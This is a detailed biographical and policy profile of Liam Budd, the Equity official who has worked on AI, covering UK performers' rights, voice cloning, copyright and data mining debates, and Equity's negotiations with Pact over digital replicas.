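# Liam Budd: the Equity official who has led the union's work on AI

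## Budd's career and job at Equity

Liam Budd is a paid official of Equity, the UK trade union for performers, including actors, voice artists, dancers and stunt performers. He works in its recorded media department, which covers film, television and audio. According to the University of Reading's *Liam Budd* (2023), a short profile on the website of a research network on synthetic media, he has led Equity's response to AI across the entertainment sector. Such profiles usually come from their subject or the subject's employer, so the claim is best treated as Equity's own view of who does the work.

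The work matters to performers because they sell their voices, faces and movements, which software can now copy and use without them present. In the spring issue of its magazine, Equity (2025) reported that the company Synthesia offered the actor and model Dan Dewhirst a job in 2021 as one of the first actors with an AI avatar. The contract left out the usual bans on misleading or political use. Equity advised him not to accept those terms, and Synthesia would not change them. He signed anyway, relying on his agent's booking conditions and the company's ethical code. In April 2023 a friend sent him a CNN report in which his avatar appeared as a news anchor, spreading what CNN called misinformation about Venezuela's economy. Few performers have much financial protection against this kind of harm, as Equity (2026) puts its members' average earnings from industry work at £15,300 a year.

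Equity has about 50,000 members, most of them freelance. They elect a council, which governs the union, and a general secretary, Paul W Fleming, who manages it and speaks for it. Budd is an employee and holds no elected post. As an industrial official, he negotiates agreements with employers, enforces them and takes up members' disputes in one part of the industry. In a job advert for similar posts, Equity also lists visiting workplaces, recruiting members and training activists as duties. Senior staff set each official's area and may change it, according to the advert, and they have changed Budd's at least once.

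### Performers' rights and the gap over imitation

Much of what Budd asks for on AI depends on the difference between copyright and performers' rights. Copyright protects works and recordings, and it usually belongs to an author or a producer. Performers' rights belong to the person who gave the performance, and they cover recordings of it. Budd told MPs in December 2024 that Equity's members typically assign or license these rights to the producer or copyright owner (Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2024). A performer may therefore no longer hold the rights by the end of a job.

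In a hypothetical case, a voice artist narrated ten audiobooks some years ago. A company now feeds the recordings into a voice-cloning program, which reads an eleventh book in a voice that listeners take for hers.

To build the clone, the company had to copy the recordings, and the law on this is fairly clear. Mathilde Pavis, a legal consultant who gave evidence alongside Budd, told the committee that mining protected material for commercial purposes requires consent in the UK. But the publisher may be able to give that consent without asking the narrator if her contract transferred all her rights, for every technology "known today or coming in the future". Pavis said that such broad clauses are becoming standard, though a contract limited to one project would leave the narrator fairly well protected.

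The eleventh book is a harder case because the narrator never spoke those sentences, so there is no recording of her reading them. The company has taken the sound of her voice, and performers' rights do not cover a sound that somebody else produces. Pavis gave the committee a historical reason. When legislators wrote these rules, in the 1960s and 1980s internationally and in 1988 for the UK, the worst imitation a performer could expect was a tribute act or a soundalike, which was no great economic threat and perhaps even a compliment. Performers can now face competition from a program that imitates them at any hour and in any quantity.

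Pavis told MPs that performers have no protection in the UK against unauthorised digital imitations. But in her fuller answer, she thought that if the developer trained the program on recordings it had no right to use, the program's output would probably infringe too. That might help the narrator if she could show what the program was trained on, but it would not help her against a developer who had the publisher's permission.

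She could also turn to data protection law, which treats a voice as personal data but wasn't designed for this purpose, or to her contract, if it has any useful terms. Pavis called the arrangement a patchwork whose parts fit together badly. She had already argued in April 2024, in the University of Reading's *Expert comment*, that people need better rights over how recordings of their voice, face or body are used.

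### From the Labour Party to Equity

Budd was a political adviser for the Labour Party, then senior external affairs and policy manager at the Incorporated Society of Musicians, a professional body. He joined Equity as a policy officer and later became an industrial official. This sequence comes from the University of Reading profile, which gives no dates. The order of the first two jobs is inferred from the profile, which works backwards from the present.

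In June 2022 Budd was a policy officer at Equity, and in that post he ran the union's campaign Stop AI Stealing the Show. By the middle of 2023 he had moved to the industrial side, and the spring/summer issue of the union's magazine listed him as "Industrial Official, Audio & New Media" (Equity, 2023). He had almost the same title when he appeared on a podcast about voice work, The Last Human Voice's *A United Front*.

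A year later, Budd's brief had changed. Equity (2024) listed him as "Industrial Official, Streaming" in the staff list of its summer magazine, and a colleague, Shannon Sailing, as the official for audio and games. The parliamentary record for December 2024 lists him as industrial official for recorded media, which is probably the name of the department rather than another change of brief. Equity (2025) still listed him under streaming in its autumn/winter issue.

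Budd moved from policy to audio between June 2022 and mid-2023, and from audio to streaming between mid-2023 and the summer of 2024. These sources don't give the exact months or his title in 2026.

The published biography's description of Budd's job dates from 3 July 2023, and Sailing had taken over a good part of that job within about a year.

### What the job involved

The 2023 profile is still the fullest description of Budd's job. He supported performers in voiceover, audiobooks, radio commercials, video games, virtual reality and "digital cloning", in which a company makes a computer imitation of a real person's voice, face or body. He resolved workplace problems, negotiated and enforced agreements, and dealt with both companies and members. The profile also credits him with launching Equity's AI toolkit, a set of guidance and contract terms.

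Some of Budd's work at Equity had little to do with AI. When the union's magazine looked into why so few artists of colour work in audio, Budd said that the field was small, that good jobs often depended on knowing a studio or producer, and that the people choosing voices were mostly white and middle-class. He added that a home studio can cost a newcomer thousands of pounds. Equity's surveys had found that only a few per cent of audio artists were from non-white backgrounds, compared with 18.3% of the British population.

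The same issue named him as the contact for narrators who wanted to help win an audiobooks agreement. There was no existing contract to enforce, and he was looking for people with enough influence over publishers to help get one.

Equity is better established in streaming, where it has side agreements with Apple, Netflix and Disney for the programmes they commission themselves. In 2024 it was renegotiating these alongside its main film and television agreement. An official for streaming would presumably work on them, but Equity's magazines do not describe Budd's role in the negotiations.

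### Why film has agreements and games do not

A collective agreement is a contract between a union and employers that sets minimum pay and conditions for everyone who works under it. Fleming told Equity's magazine that an employer who breaches a collective agreement, unlike one who breaches guidelines, may face a penalty.

Most British film, television and theatre runs on agreements of this kind. Film and television have them largely because Equity can negotiate with Pact, the trade body for production and distribution companies. The terms usually last a few years, and the streaming companies' side agreements build on them. Many of the people who work on these productions are Equity members, which gives producers a reason to negotiate. Budd told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that this arrangement lets the two sides in film and television settle problems between themselves, and that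 large parts of the entertainment industry have nothing like it.

He named audio and video games as the exceptions. "Audio" is slightly too broad, because in 2023 Equity had listed radio and commercials among the areas where collective bargaining is standard practice. The main gap in audio was audiobooks, a UK industry worth £222.5 million. Two thirds of the audio artists in an Equity survey did some audiobook work. Fees varied between companies, and narrators were commonly given take-it-or-leave-it contracts that included a waiver of their rights. Equity met major publishers and studios to propose minimum rates, but some publishers refused to bargain.

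In games, Sailing blamed the way the work is organised. She told Equity's magazine that there are a vast number of developers, that many of them outsource recording to studios, and that performers work on many kinds of short contract. These studios, known in the trade as vendors, set the fees. Persuading one developer or vendor therefore changes very little.

Equity still signed an agreement with a single studio in 2021, which it called the UK's first for video game voice actors. Sailing said several major studios were in the process of joining but backed out at the last minute. Their withdrawal counts against a purely structural explanation, as does the existence of Ukie, the games industry's trade body, which could in principle do what Pact does. Ravindran (2024) reported in *Screaming, Shouting, NDAs* that Ukie had no collective agreement with Equity. Equity members leafleted Ukie's annual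 meeting in October 2024, and by spring 2025 the union was saying outright that games companies refuse to use union agreements. John Barclay, then Equity's assistant general secretary for recorded media, made the same complaint in ArtsProfessional's *Equity calls on video games industry to introduce union-negotiated agreements*, and noted that such agreements are normal in the United States.

The fragmentation probably makes it easier for vendors to refuse a collective agreement. A vendor that signs alone takes on costs its rivals avoid, and a performer who turns down a bad contract is easy to replace. It is unclear what became of the 2021 deal. Fleming has since told PoliticsHome that "not a single video game is on a collective agreement".

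The lack of agreements makes the legal gap worse. A film actor may get limits on cloning through the union's contract even if Parliament does nothing, while our invented narrator has only the law and whatever she can negotiate herself.

### Minimum rates without an agreement

In August 2024 Equity published recommended minimum rates for performers in video games, where pay varied widely. The actor David Menkin told Equity's magazine that the standard fee had barely moved since the mid-1990s, when an interim deal with EA Games gave performers £500 for recording more than 50 lines, with all future use included. He said the number 50 reflected how much memory the discs had. The magazine also cited a major audio supplier that offered its lowest tier of performers £200 an hour in 2022, and an agent who recalled a Hollywood actor getting £100,000 for a four-hour session, which is 125 times as much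 per hour.

The rates apply to "AAA" games, the expensive titles from major publishers. *Off the back of US strike, UK union sets minimum pay* (The Next Web, 2024) reported that they include minimum fees for voice work by the hour, motion and performance capture by the day, promotional work, and each half hour of overtime. Equity's plans also covered payment for later use of a performance, and time limits on sessions of shouting or screaming. Menkin had damaged his throat in one such session and lost other work as a result. In guidance accompanying the rates, Equity asked companies to warn actors about sexual or violent scenes, provide scripts, and protect performers from unethical uses of AI.

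Games companies do not have to pay these rates, and Equity has no contract to enforce. The rates do give performers and agents a figure to cite, which makes it harder for a studio to pass off a low offer as normal. Equity presented them as a step towards proper agreements, which it invited studios to negotiate.

The Next Web linked the timing to the strike that SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, had just begun against major games companies. The strike surely helped with publicity, but Equity had also been unable to act sooner because legal advice, which it now considers out of date, stopped it from publishing minimum rates in sectors without an agreement.

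Sailing was the official for games by the time the games rates came out, and she presented them to members. The evidence does not support crediting Budd with the rates, and neither Equity's feature on the plans nor The Next Web's report mentions him. He may have done some of the groundwork while games were still part of his job, as they were in 2023, but there is no source for this. Equity (2025) issued recommended rates for audiobooks in August 2025, two years after it had asked narrators to contact Budd about winning an agreement. By then, audio was also Sailing's area.

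## The campaign and guidance Budd worked on

Equity launched Stop AI Stealing the Show in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. The campaign aimed to persuade the government to give performers control over AI copies of their work. According to the University of Reading profile, Budd "spearheaded" it as a policy officer.

The campaign's main document, Equity's *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2022), has no named author. Budd repeated one of its sentences almost word for word that June, in an interview for a UKTN article of the same title. He may have written the report or just been using the union's talking points.

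Equity's central demand was that the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 be changed to cover imitations of performances. It adopted a remedy from Mathilde Pavis, under which Parliament could either widen the legal meaning of "recording" and "copy" to include synthetic versions or create a separate right over the reproduction of a performance. Either change would probably give the narrator in the earlier example a claim over the eleventh book.

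The union also asked for image rights, ratification of the Beijing treaty on performers, and government research into AI's effect on entertainment. It also wanted the UK to adopt parts of an EU copyright directive that let performers claim more when their original pay turns out to be disproportionately low.

In the report, Equity also promised members that it would provide educational tools, negotiate with AI companies, add terms on synthetic performance to its film, television and radio agreements, and seek consent and payment when companies reuse old performances, even after a performer's death. Much of the union's later work on AI follows this list, which is the best reason to treat the campaign as the start of a programme.

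On 25 May 2022, Claire Hanna of the Social Democratic and Labour Party tabled a motion in Parliament supporting the campaign. UKTN credited the campaign with securing it. Such motions let MPs register an opinion, but they rarely lead to a debate and do not bind the government. The motion eventually drew 26 signatures, none from Conservatives, who were then in power (UK Parliament, 2022). Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat signatory, later led a debate on AI and creative workers.

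When a member of the Lords asked about Equity's report, the government replied that the UK already had strong protections for performers' rights, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business. The minister Chris Philp gave much the same answer when the Labour MP Alex Davies-Jones proposed an amendment to the Online Safety Bill on performers and AI. She withdrew it, and an Equity spokesperson told ArtsProfessional that it had been a probing amendment, the kind MPs use to find out a minister's position.

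### What the surveys can show

Equity supported its case with a survey run from 30 November 2021 to 4 January 2022. Of the 430 respondents, 65% thought AI threatened employment in the performing arts, including 93% of the audio artists. Of those who had done AI work, 79% felt they had not fully understood their performers' rights before signing the contract.

Equity did not say in the report how it recruited the respondents. Variety described them as Equity members. If so, they made up less than 1% of the union, which then had over 47,000 members. Performers already worried about AI had more reason to answer, so the 65% is a poor guide to what performers in general believed. The gap between audio artists and other respondents is a little more informative, because the same bias presumably affected both groups.

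The 79% figure covers only the minority of respondents who had done AI work, probably 18%, or about 77 people. Four in ten of them had done performance capture, which records an actor's movements with cameras or sensors and need not involve cloning anyone. Equity also reported no comparison with ordinary jobs, where performers may understand their rights just as badly.

The written comments are in some ways better evidence, because a few honest accounts are enough to show that a practice exists. One voice artist said an AI company wanted 30 minutes of narration in various styles as an audition. A screen performer had a 3D body scan after signing a non-disclosure agreement and later learned that the production could reuse the scan elsewhere. Other comments have less to do with AI. One artist complained of hearing their voice in advertisements that they believed their contract did not allow,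 which could also happen with an ordinary recording.

In October 2026, Equity (2026) published a much larger survey, of over 2,100 members. It found that 91% supported personality rights to deal with exploitation by AI. Of those whose voice or likeness had been digitally captured, only 13% felt confident that they would be told about its uses and be happy with them.

In the first survey, 93% wanted a law against AI reproducing a performance without consent. That is close to the 91% in 2026, but Equity asked about a different legal right in each survey, so the results don't establish a trend. The 13% is the more useful new finding because it concerns people who have been through the process. Their distrust persisted more than three years after Equity gave members contract terms meant to settle such questions in advance.

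### The data mining plan

Within months of the campaign asking for stronger rights, the government proposed to weaken existing ones. On 28 June 2022 the Intellectual Property Office, the agency responsible for copyright, announced a plan to let anyone copy material protected by copyright for text and data mining, which is automated analysis of that material. The plan would have extended an existing exception for non-commercial research to cover any purpose, including commercial AI development, and rights holders would not have been able to opt out.

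Equity's elected Audio Committee wrote an open letter against the plan to Dean Russell, the new minister for enterprise and markets, which The Stage quoted at length. The committee argued that performers would be especially exposed because they have less control over how their work circulates. They often cannot get a recording taken off the internet or moved to a site that restricts access. An AI developer could therefore find plenty of their work freely accessible online, even if the performers objected.

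The committee wanted the government to drop the exception, or at least to exclude data about a person's image, voice or likeness. That exclusion might have helped performers nearly as much as dropping the exception, since almost any recording of an actor contains a voice or a face, but it would have done nothing for novelists or composers.

The government gave way early in 2023. On 17 January a Lords committee called for an immediate pause, as Mondaq's *UK withdraws plans for broader text and data mining* reported. Two weeks later the culture minister Julia Lopez told a Commons committee that she was "pretty confident" the plan would not go ahead in its original form. The science minister George Freeman confirmed this on 1 February, in the debate that Olney led. In a written answer that May, he promised instead a code of practice that AI developers and rights holders would help write.

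Equity's magazine called this "a fantastic victory for Equity members". It credited members who had written to MPs, posted on social media and developed guidance, and said their efforts had culminated in a meeting between Fleming and Lopez. In his own column, Fleming said he was in that meeting because of the members and the Audio Committee. Neither piece mentions Budd. He may well have worked on the issue, but no source credits him with the result.

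Equity's share of the credit is also hard to measure. In the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Olney cites objections from music, publishing and visual arts bodies as well as Equity. Damian Collins, a Conservative who had briefly been the minister responsible, said in the same debate that the government had picked the most extreme option available. UK Music's *Cross party MPs support against copyright exception leads to key ministerial announcement* credited MPs and described a whole industry united against the plan.

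Lopez had told the Lords committee that she was "fairly confident" the proposals would not proceed, according to Slaughter and May's *House of Lords minutes indicate proposed new TDM exception to be shelved*. She probably said this during the inquiry that led to the January report. If so, she may have made up her mind before she met Fleming, whose column places their meeting in 2023. Equity was probably one of several groups that made the plan too hard to defend. The magazine warned members that the plan might return in another form, and a version with an opt-out later did.

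### The AI toolkit

Equity launched its AI toolkit on 8 June 2023. Televisual reported that the launch followed a "huge" increase in members asking for advice, support and legal representation. Budd's profile credits him with the launch, but Equity designed the toolkit with Pavis. British Theatre Guide listed the toolkit's contents as a statement on the ethical use of AI, model clauses, a template contract and a template takedown notice.

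The model clauses are for ordinary jobs. A performer asks the hirer to add them to the contract, and the hirer agrees not to clone the performance without consent. If the narrator's ten audiobook contracts had included such clauses, the publisher would have breached them by licensing her recordings to a voice-cloning company without asking her. But a publisher can refuse the clauses and hire somebody else. They are weakest in fields with take-it-or-leave-it contracts, where performers most need them.

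Performers who are willing to be cloned can use the template contract. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, Equity advises them to agree first on how far the hirer may use their voice or image, where the result will appear, and how the work will be made. They are also advised to keep the right to further payment if the hirer goes beyond the agreed use. These terms are a big change for a hirer who is used to buying all the rights at once. One respondent to the 2021–22 survey had seen audiobook jobs advertised as in-house research, with contracts that let the company own the performer's voice forever.

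Equity's 2022 report claimed that performers could not sign contracts authorising synthetic versions of their work until the law recognised a right over them. The template contract suggests that this was too strong, because two parties can agree terms for the use of a voice whether or not anyone owns it. The lack of a right still hurts the performer, because she has less to bargain with if the hirer could lawfully imitate her without a contract, and her contract does not bind a stranger who clones her from a recording found online.

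A performer can send the takedown letter to a platform or website to demand the removal of material that infringes her rights. The letter should work fairly well against an unauthorised copy of a real recording, but if the material is an imitation, the platform can reply that it infringes nothing. The government had said that performers' rights cover reproductions made with any technology, including AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin called this "something of a red herring" because it still left imitations uncovered, and pointed instead to the right under data protection law to have personal data erased.

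Pavis described the toolkit as a "very good, but temporary" solution until the government reformed the law. Budd told Walfisz (2023), in *How the UK's performers union is protecting actors against AI*, that Equity was "setting out new industry standards", and added that the government needed to step in with proper regulation. No hirer had to accept the toolkit's terms, so "standards" overstated their force.

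Equity came closer to an enforceable standard in November 2026, when it announced an agreement with Pact. Almost 8,000 members had until 30 November to vote on whether to approve it. The three-year offer included protections for performers' digital likenesses, higher pay and new rules on auditions (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). Equity described the AI protections as the first collective ones in UK film and television (C21Media, 2026, *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers*).

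A collective agreement means that performers no longer have to raise the subject of cloning themselves and risk losing the job. In 2022, Equity promised to seek such terms, and it took four and a half years to get an offer in the part of the industry where the union is strongest. The deal would not cover audiobooks or games, where performers still depend on documents like the toolkit. Creamer quoted Fleming on the negotiations and did not mention Budd.

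### Budd's article for voice actors

While Equity was still drafting the template contract, Budd explained the thinking behind it in an article for The Buzz, a voiceover magazine. The article is partly a recruitment pitch, and he ends it by urging readers to join the union. It is also the fullest statement of his views from this period published under his own name.

Budd began by writing that AI cannot replace human creative expression, and that it could benefit the industry if companies apply it ethically and work with unions and the workforce. A few paragraphs later, he warned that the technology was already starting to replace jobs. The claims are in tension, but both can be true. A publisher may use a synthetic narrator that is a poor substitute for a human one if it cares more about cost than listeners care about quality.

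He gave no example of a benefit. The 2022 report had said AI might open up more work to deaf and disabled performers, and might let a performer earn more by appearing in several productions at once. The second benefit could leave other union members with less work. If one actor's replica takes five parts, four other actors may be out of a job. Consent and fair payment protect the actor whose voice or face a company copies, but do much less for colleagues who lose work to the replica.

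Budd's argument about fees is stronger. He wrote that voice actors often receive a single payment for a voice that a company may use forever and on thousands of projects. If a company pays £1,000 for a clone and uses it on 2,000 projects, the performer earns 50p for each, and may have lost some of those jobs to the clone. A company could answer that it takes a risk too, since many synthetic voices will never find a market, and that a large enough one-off fee could be fair. But neither side can know how large is enough when the contract sets no limit on use, which is a good reason to prefer a licence for stated purposes, with further payment for new ones.

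Budd wrote that Equity had no set rates for AI voice work, but that members could ask the union for general guidance on an offer.

He also wrote that companies and others were using actors' voices without permission, in the UK and around the world. He cited no cases or figures, and asked members to contact the union if it had happened to them. The 2022 report included the prominent case of Bev Standing, a Canadian voice actor who backed the campaign. She sued TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, alleging that a popular feature of the app used her voice without consent. She said she had made the recordings about three years earlier, for what she understood to be a translation job.

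## Budd's evidence to Parliament and what followed

The fullest public record of Budd's views is the evidence he gave to the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 11 December 2024, during its inquiry into British film and high-end television. He appeared with Mathilde Pavis and Ed Newton-Rex, the chief executive of Fairly Trained, which campaigns for AI companies to license the work they train on. Newton-Rex had released a public statement against unlicensed training that October. More than 36,000 people had signed it by the hearing, and Budd said many of them were Equity members.

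The session had to finish before Prime Minister's Questions, and the chair asked for short answers. Budd's answers were often only a few sentences long, so he asserted some points he might have argued for with more time.

### Why performers are more exposed

Budd told MPs that performers and copyright owners both want copyright protected, but that AI affects performers more. He said this was because producers usually end up with performers' rights, and because the material at stake is performers' own image, voice or likeness, which he called sensitive data.

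Losing control of rights is a separate problem from the personal harm of having one's likeness misused. An author who keeps her copyright can sell a licence or sue, while a performer who has signed her rights away depends on the producer to do so. The personal harm can arise even when nobody loses a job, as Dan Dewhirst found when his avatar was used to read false news about Venezuela. But neither problem shows that performers lose more money than illustrators or composers, and Budd gave no figures for either group.

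He also said that AI was already replacing his members, who had to compete with systems trained on their own work without their consent. He thought audio artists and supporting artists (background performers) were worst affected. Earlier that morning, Nick Lynes, co-chief executive of Flawless, had given the committee a more reassuring account. Flawless makes software that changes an actor's lip movements to match new dialogue. Lynes said that synthetic voices could not yet manage the full range of a performance, and that his company used real voice actors for dubbing. His point about synthetic voices may have been true of drama in 2024, but training videos and phone menus do not need that range.

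Budd also argued that unlicensed training cuts off another potential source of income from performers' existing work. Performers earn money project by project and often rely on secondary payments, which they receive when a production is sold on or stays in use. Budd asked the government to encourage AI models built on lawful and ethical data. That would help with the lost income and the complaint about theft, but licensed models can displace performers too.

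### The opt-out

The government was about to consult on copyright and AI, and the witnesses expected it to consider an opt-out, under which developers could train on protected work unless the rights holder had refused. Budd told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that ministers should "absolutely abandon" the idea. He said it would be "catastrophic for the industry" and that the EU's experience showed it was not feasible.

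Newton-Rex gave most of the reasons against an opt-out. An actor might post a notice on her website refusing AI training, but a program can collect lawful copies of her work from sites she does not control, such as a broadcaster's or a festival's, where the notice does not appear. Newton-Rex added that most people who are offered an opt-out miss the chance to use it. Pavis said that, according to studies from the EU, companies collecting data online were ignoring refusals. She also thought an opt-out would probably breach international treaties, which allow exceptions to copyright only in limited circumstances and only if they do not interfere with the owner's commercial use of the work.

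The practical argument is strong against a refusal attached to a web page. It would be weaker against a central register that could identify a recording wherever it appeared, but someone would have to build the register and make developers check it. The treaty argument is less settled, since the EU had adopted an opt-out despite it.

Performers would also often lack the power to refuse, because it would belong to the rights holder, who is often the producer. The witnesses did not spell this out. If the narrator's publisher owns all the rights in her ten audiobooks, she cannot opt out, and under the system that Newton-Rex preferred, she could not stop the publisher from selling a training licence. Budd came close to this point when he asked for the consultation to include specific questions on performers' rights, which he said often get lost in a debate about copyright owners.

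Ministers have since withdrawn a plan to relax copyright law for AI companies after widespread opposition from the creative industries, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), a news story produced with AI tools. The story does not use the word "opt-out", but its description of the plan fits the scheme that Budd opposed. He was one of many objectors, and no source credits his evidence with the withdrawal.

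### What Budd asked for

Near the end of the session Budd listed so many requests that the chair, Caroline Dinenage, called it "quite a Christmas list".

Budd began with the Beijing treaty, an international agreement on performers' rights in film, television and other audiovisual recordings. He wanted the government to implement it and extend moral rights to audiovisual performances. Moral rights allow performers to be credited and to object to harmful distortions of their performances. He also wanted the law to stop performers from waiving these rights. Budd said the government was already obliged to implement the treaty. Equity had been asking it to ratify the treaty since 2022, so the UK had probably signed it but not yet ratified it.

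Without the ban on waivers, a publisher or studio that offers take-it-or-leave-it contracts could put a waiver in all of them. But the ban would also worry producers, who routinely recut and dub films, because one actor might object, and it would stop actors from selling waivers they were happy to sell. Moral rights in a performance may not cover a scene that software generates from nothing, since there may be no original performance to distort. They would be more useful against a producer who changes the words in an actor's filmed speech.

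Budd said the UK needed strong image rights and could look to Guernsey for inspiration, a self-governing island in the English Channel where people can register their image. Pavis had told MPs that they could either repair the existing laws one by one or create a new right over a person's likeness. She had warned them not to make any new right transferable, because media companies and platforms would end up owning it.

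With a right like this, the narrator would not have to find out what the company used to train its software. Registration would also make it easier to prove who holds the right, but it suits a film star with a lawyer better than an ordinary performer, who may not register until after a company has cloned her.

He also asked for clear enforcement of data protection law and guidance on how it fits with intellectual property. Members were already relying on the toolkit's advice about both. Equity is still unhappy with enforcement, which it calls "completely lacking" in *Protect Performers*, its petition for new rights on Megaphone UK.

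Budd also wanted certainty that companies could not use old contracts as permission for AI training. The 1990s deal with EA Games shows why, since it covered all future use when nobody involved was thinking about voice cloning. A company could argue that this includes AI training, while a performer could reply that she agreed to appear in video games, not to train an AI to replace her. Pavis pointed to France, where an intellectual property contract must contain certain terms to be enforceable. She said this had improved practice even where workers have no union, which makes it an attractive model for games and audiobooks.

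Finally, he asked for a separate inquiry into video games, where Equity lacks the agreements it has in film. Pavis told the committee that this mattered for film too, because many people in independent film support themselves with jobs in games and commercials, and losing those jobs could leave film with fewer people to hire.

### The government's position on digital replicas

By November 2026, Equity had turned the idea of image rights into a more detailed proposal for what it now calls personality rights, which would cover a person's appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Professional performers would have a property right that they could license for agreed uses and periods. Everyone, including non-performers, could object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution. Time limits would partly address Pavis's concern about transfers, although a studio could still ask for a very long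 and very broad licence.

On 30 November Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Judi Dench and others called for these rights in an open letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy. Equity said more than 5,000 of its members had signed it. Bryant (2026) put the total at over 6,000 in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*.

The letter made a much broader case than the union's 2022 campaign, citing sexual abuse and political deepfakes as well as performers' livelihoods. Equity (2026) had already linked personality rights to a pledge by Nandy to tackle abusive and non-consensual images. The broader case probably appeals to more MPs, but it led the signatories to overstate the gap in the law. They wrote that "there are no protections in place", but Inquisitr pointed out that UK law already bans making or sharing fake intimate images without permission. John Enser, a lawyer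 at the firm CMS, was more careful. Like Pavis, he thought a voice clone probably infringes somebody's rights, though perhaps a studio's rather than the actor's.

In 2022, the government told Equity that performers already had strong protections. In a government report, it now accepts that UK law gives people no general right to their image, and that unauthorised replicas can take work and earnings from performers, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). The report also lists the benefits of authorised replicas, which can lower producers' costs and bring performers extra income.

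The culture department replied to the November letter that it wanted to protect people's likenesses without holding back "legitimate innovation", and promised a consultation on digital replicas before the end of 2026. The consultation is some progress on one of Budd's requests, but it does not commit ministers to a new law. Inquisitr's account of the government's plans does not mention the Beijing treaty, old contracts or an inquiry into games.

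### The case for waiting

Lynes thought it was dangerous to legislate too quickly for a technology that was changing so fast, and preferred a regular dialogue until the right moment became clear. He told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that courts around the world were still deciding how copyright applies to AI, and that distributors were so worried about the outcome that they avoided tools whose makers could not show where the training data came from. He also said that unions and guilds were powerful enough to restrain producers.

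Lynes had a commercial interest in this arrangement because Flawless sells software that records performers' consent and the source of its data, which would appeal to nervous distributors. Others in the AI business disagreed with him. Benjamin Field, whose company made a podcast with a synthetic version of the late broadcaster Michael Parkinson, replied that industry bodies had spent 18 months to two years agreeing on principles and now wanted legislation to back them up. He had licensed Parkinson's voice, but told MPs that nothing required another producer to do the same.

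Budd agreed with part of Lynes's argument, having said himself that film and television could sort out their problems through collective bargaining. They differed more over cases outside film and television. A distributor's caution restrains a company that needs to sell it a film, but it does nothing to stop a stranger from posting a cloned voice online, and little to restrain a games studio that has no union agreement and publishes its own work. The caution may not last either, because distributors will have much less to fear if the courts decide that unlicensed training is lawful.

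Even in film, Lynes was relying on unions to get terms that Equity did not yet have.

### The negotiations with Pact

Budd told MPs that Equity had been negotiating AI protections for film and television for six months. He said both sides accepted that performers should give consent and receive payment, and that he hoped to have a new framework "in the new year".

Equity and Pact had not reached a deal by late June 2025. Equity organised an open letter telling Pact that performers would not accept an agreement without key AI protections, and 1,472 performers had signed it when 4RFV's *Nearly 1.5k Actors Send Open Letter To Pact On AI* (2025) came out. The letter also alleged that productions had scanned performers on set without their informed consent. Far Out's *1,500 actors claim they have been digitally scanned for AI without consent* interpreted this as a claim by every signatory to have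 been scanned, but people also sign such letters on behalf of colleagues.

In December Equity asked members whether they were prepared to refuse digital scanning on set. Screen Daily reported that the union invited 7,746 people to vote, all of whom had worked under a Pact agreement since the last negotiation in 2021. Turnout was 75.1%, or roughly 5,800 people, and 99.6% of them voted yes, with only a couple of dozen against. This is much better evidence of performers' opinions than Equity's early survey, because the union balloted a defined group and most of them replied.

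It was still an indicative ballot, which tests support but does not legally protect members who take industrial action. Refusing a scan would count as industrial action short of a strike, and Equity needed a formal statutory ballot before it could call for that, according to the trade publication IBC. Members therefore risked nothing by voting yes, and some might have felt differently with a job at stake.

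Pact responded that most productions do not scan their cast and that scanning has long supported special effects, according to Particle.news' *UK Actors Vote Overwhelmingly to Refuse On-Set Digital Scans*. If so, a refusal would not have troubled most producers, but it could have been a serious problem for expensive films with a lot of visual effects, which presumably do more of the scanning.

The vote seems to have worked. After about 18 months without agreement, Pact made an improved offer by a set deadline in January 2026, including new wording on AI. Morning Star reported that Paul W Fleming credited the members' determination. In a statement carried by BroadwayWorld (2026), he also said that Equity would hold a statutory ballot if Pact refused the protections the union needed. Other pressures may have contributed, but the offer came within weeks of the ballot after a long wait, which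 is good evidence that the threat mattered.

Equity then raised its demands. In April it sent a delegation to Los Angeles, where SAG-AFTRA was negotiating with the American studios, and met producers who also work under the Pact agreement. The Canary (2026) reported in June that Equity wanted the rights set out in the new American contract. According to the law firm Wiggin, these included consent before a producer uses a replica to dub a performance into another language, security for stored replicas, and protections for "no-scan" replicas. Producers can make no-scan replicas even if the actor refuses to be scanned, so Equity needed contract terms on replicas however its members voted.

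The offer that Equity announced in November would require producers to get a performer's permission for each project, instead of one blanket consent, and to pay for using the performer's digital replica. Only people with a legitimate business need could have access to it. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) quotes the offer as saying that producers could not use a replica during a strike "in any circumstance where consent is required for such use". Because this ban covers only uses that require consent, a producer could presumably keep making any changes the agreement allows without consent while the actors are on strike.

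Equity had sought informed consent before anyone used performances to train AI, but it told members that the offer contains no explicit protection on this. It also failed to win safeguards on deleting replicas. A producer would need fresh permission to use an old replica in a new project, but the file could stay on a server for years, and the performer would have to trust the company to look after it.

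Fleming called the terms "the best AI provisions in the business". This is hard to check against the American contract because, as EconoTimes noted, Equity's public summary does not give the detailed terms. Equity also described them as the first collective AI protections in UK film and television, but its members had already approved an agreement in June for programmes commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. That agreement requires informed consent before a producer digitally recreates or reuses a performance.

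The rest of the offer would help with the secondary payments Budd had worried about in Parliament. The agreement would cover 10 years of television use instead of 15, so performers would receive further payments sooner. Minimum fees would rise by 9% over three years in television and by 24.1% on films with budgets above £50 million. Members had to accept or reject the whole package, so a yes vote would not show that they were satisfied with the AI terms.

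Budd's role in the Pact negotiations is unclear. He told MPs that "we" were in negotiation, which could mean that he took part himself or only that Equity did. He was probably involved to some extent, because he had been Equity's official for streaming and the Pact agreement sets minimum terms for Apple, Netflix and Disney productions. But Fleming announced the ballot result and spoke for the union about both of Pact's offers, and no source credits Budd with any of the terms.

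Voting closed at noon on 30 November 2026, and reports from that day do not include the result. If members accepted the offer, it will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029. Budd had hoped to have a framework two years earlier, in the new year of 2025.

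## What Budd has told the press

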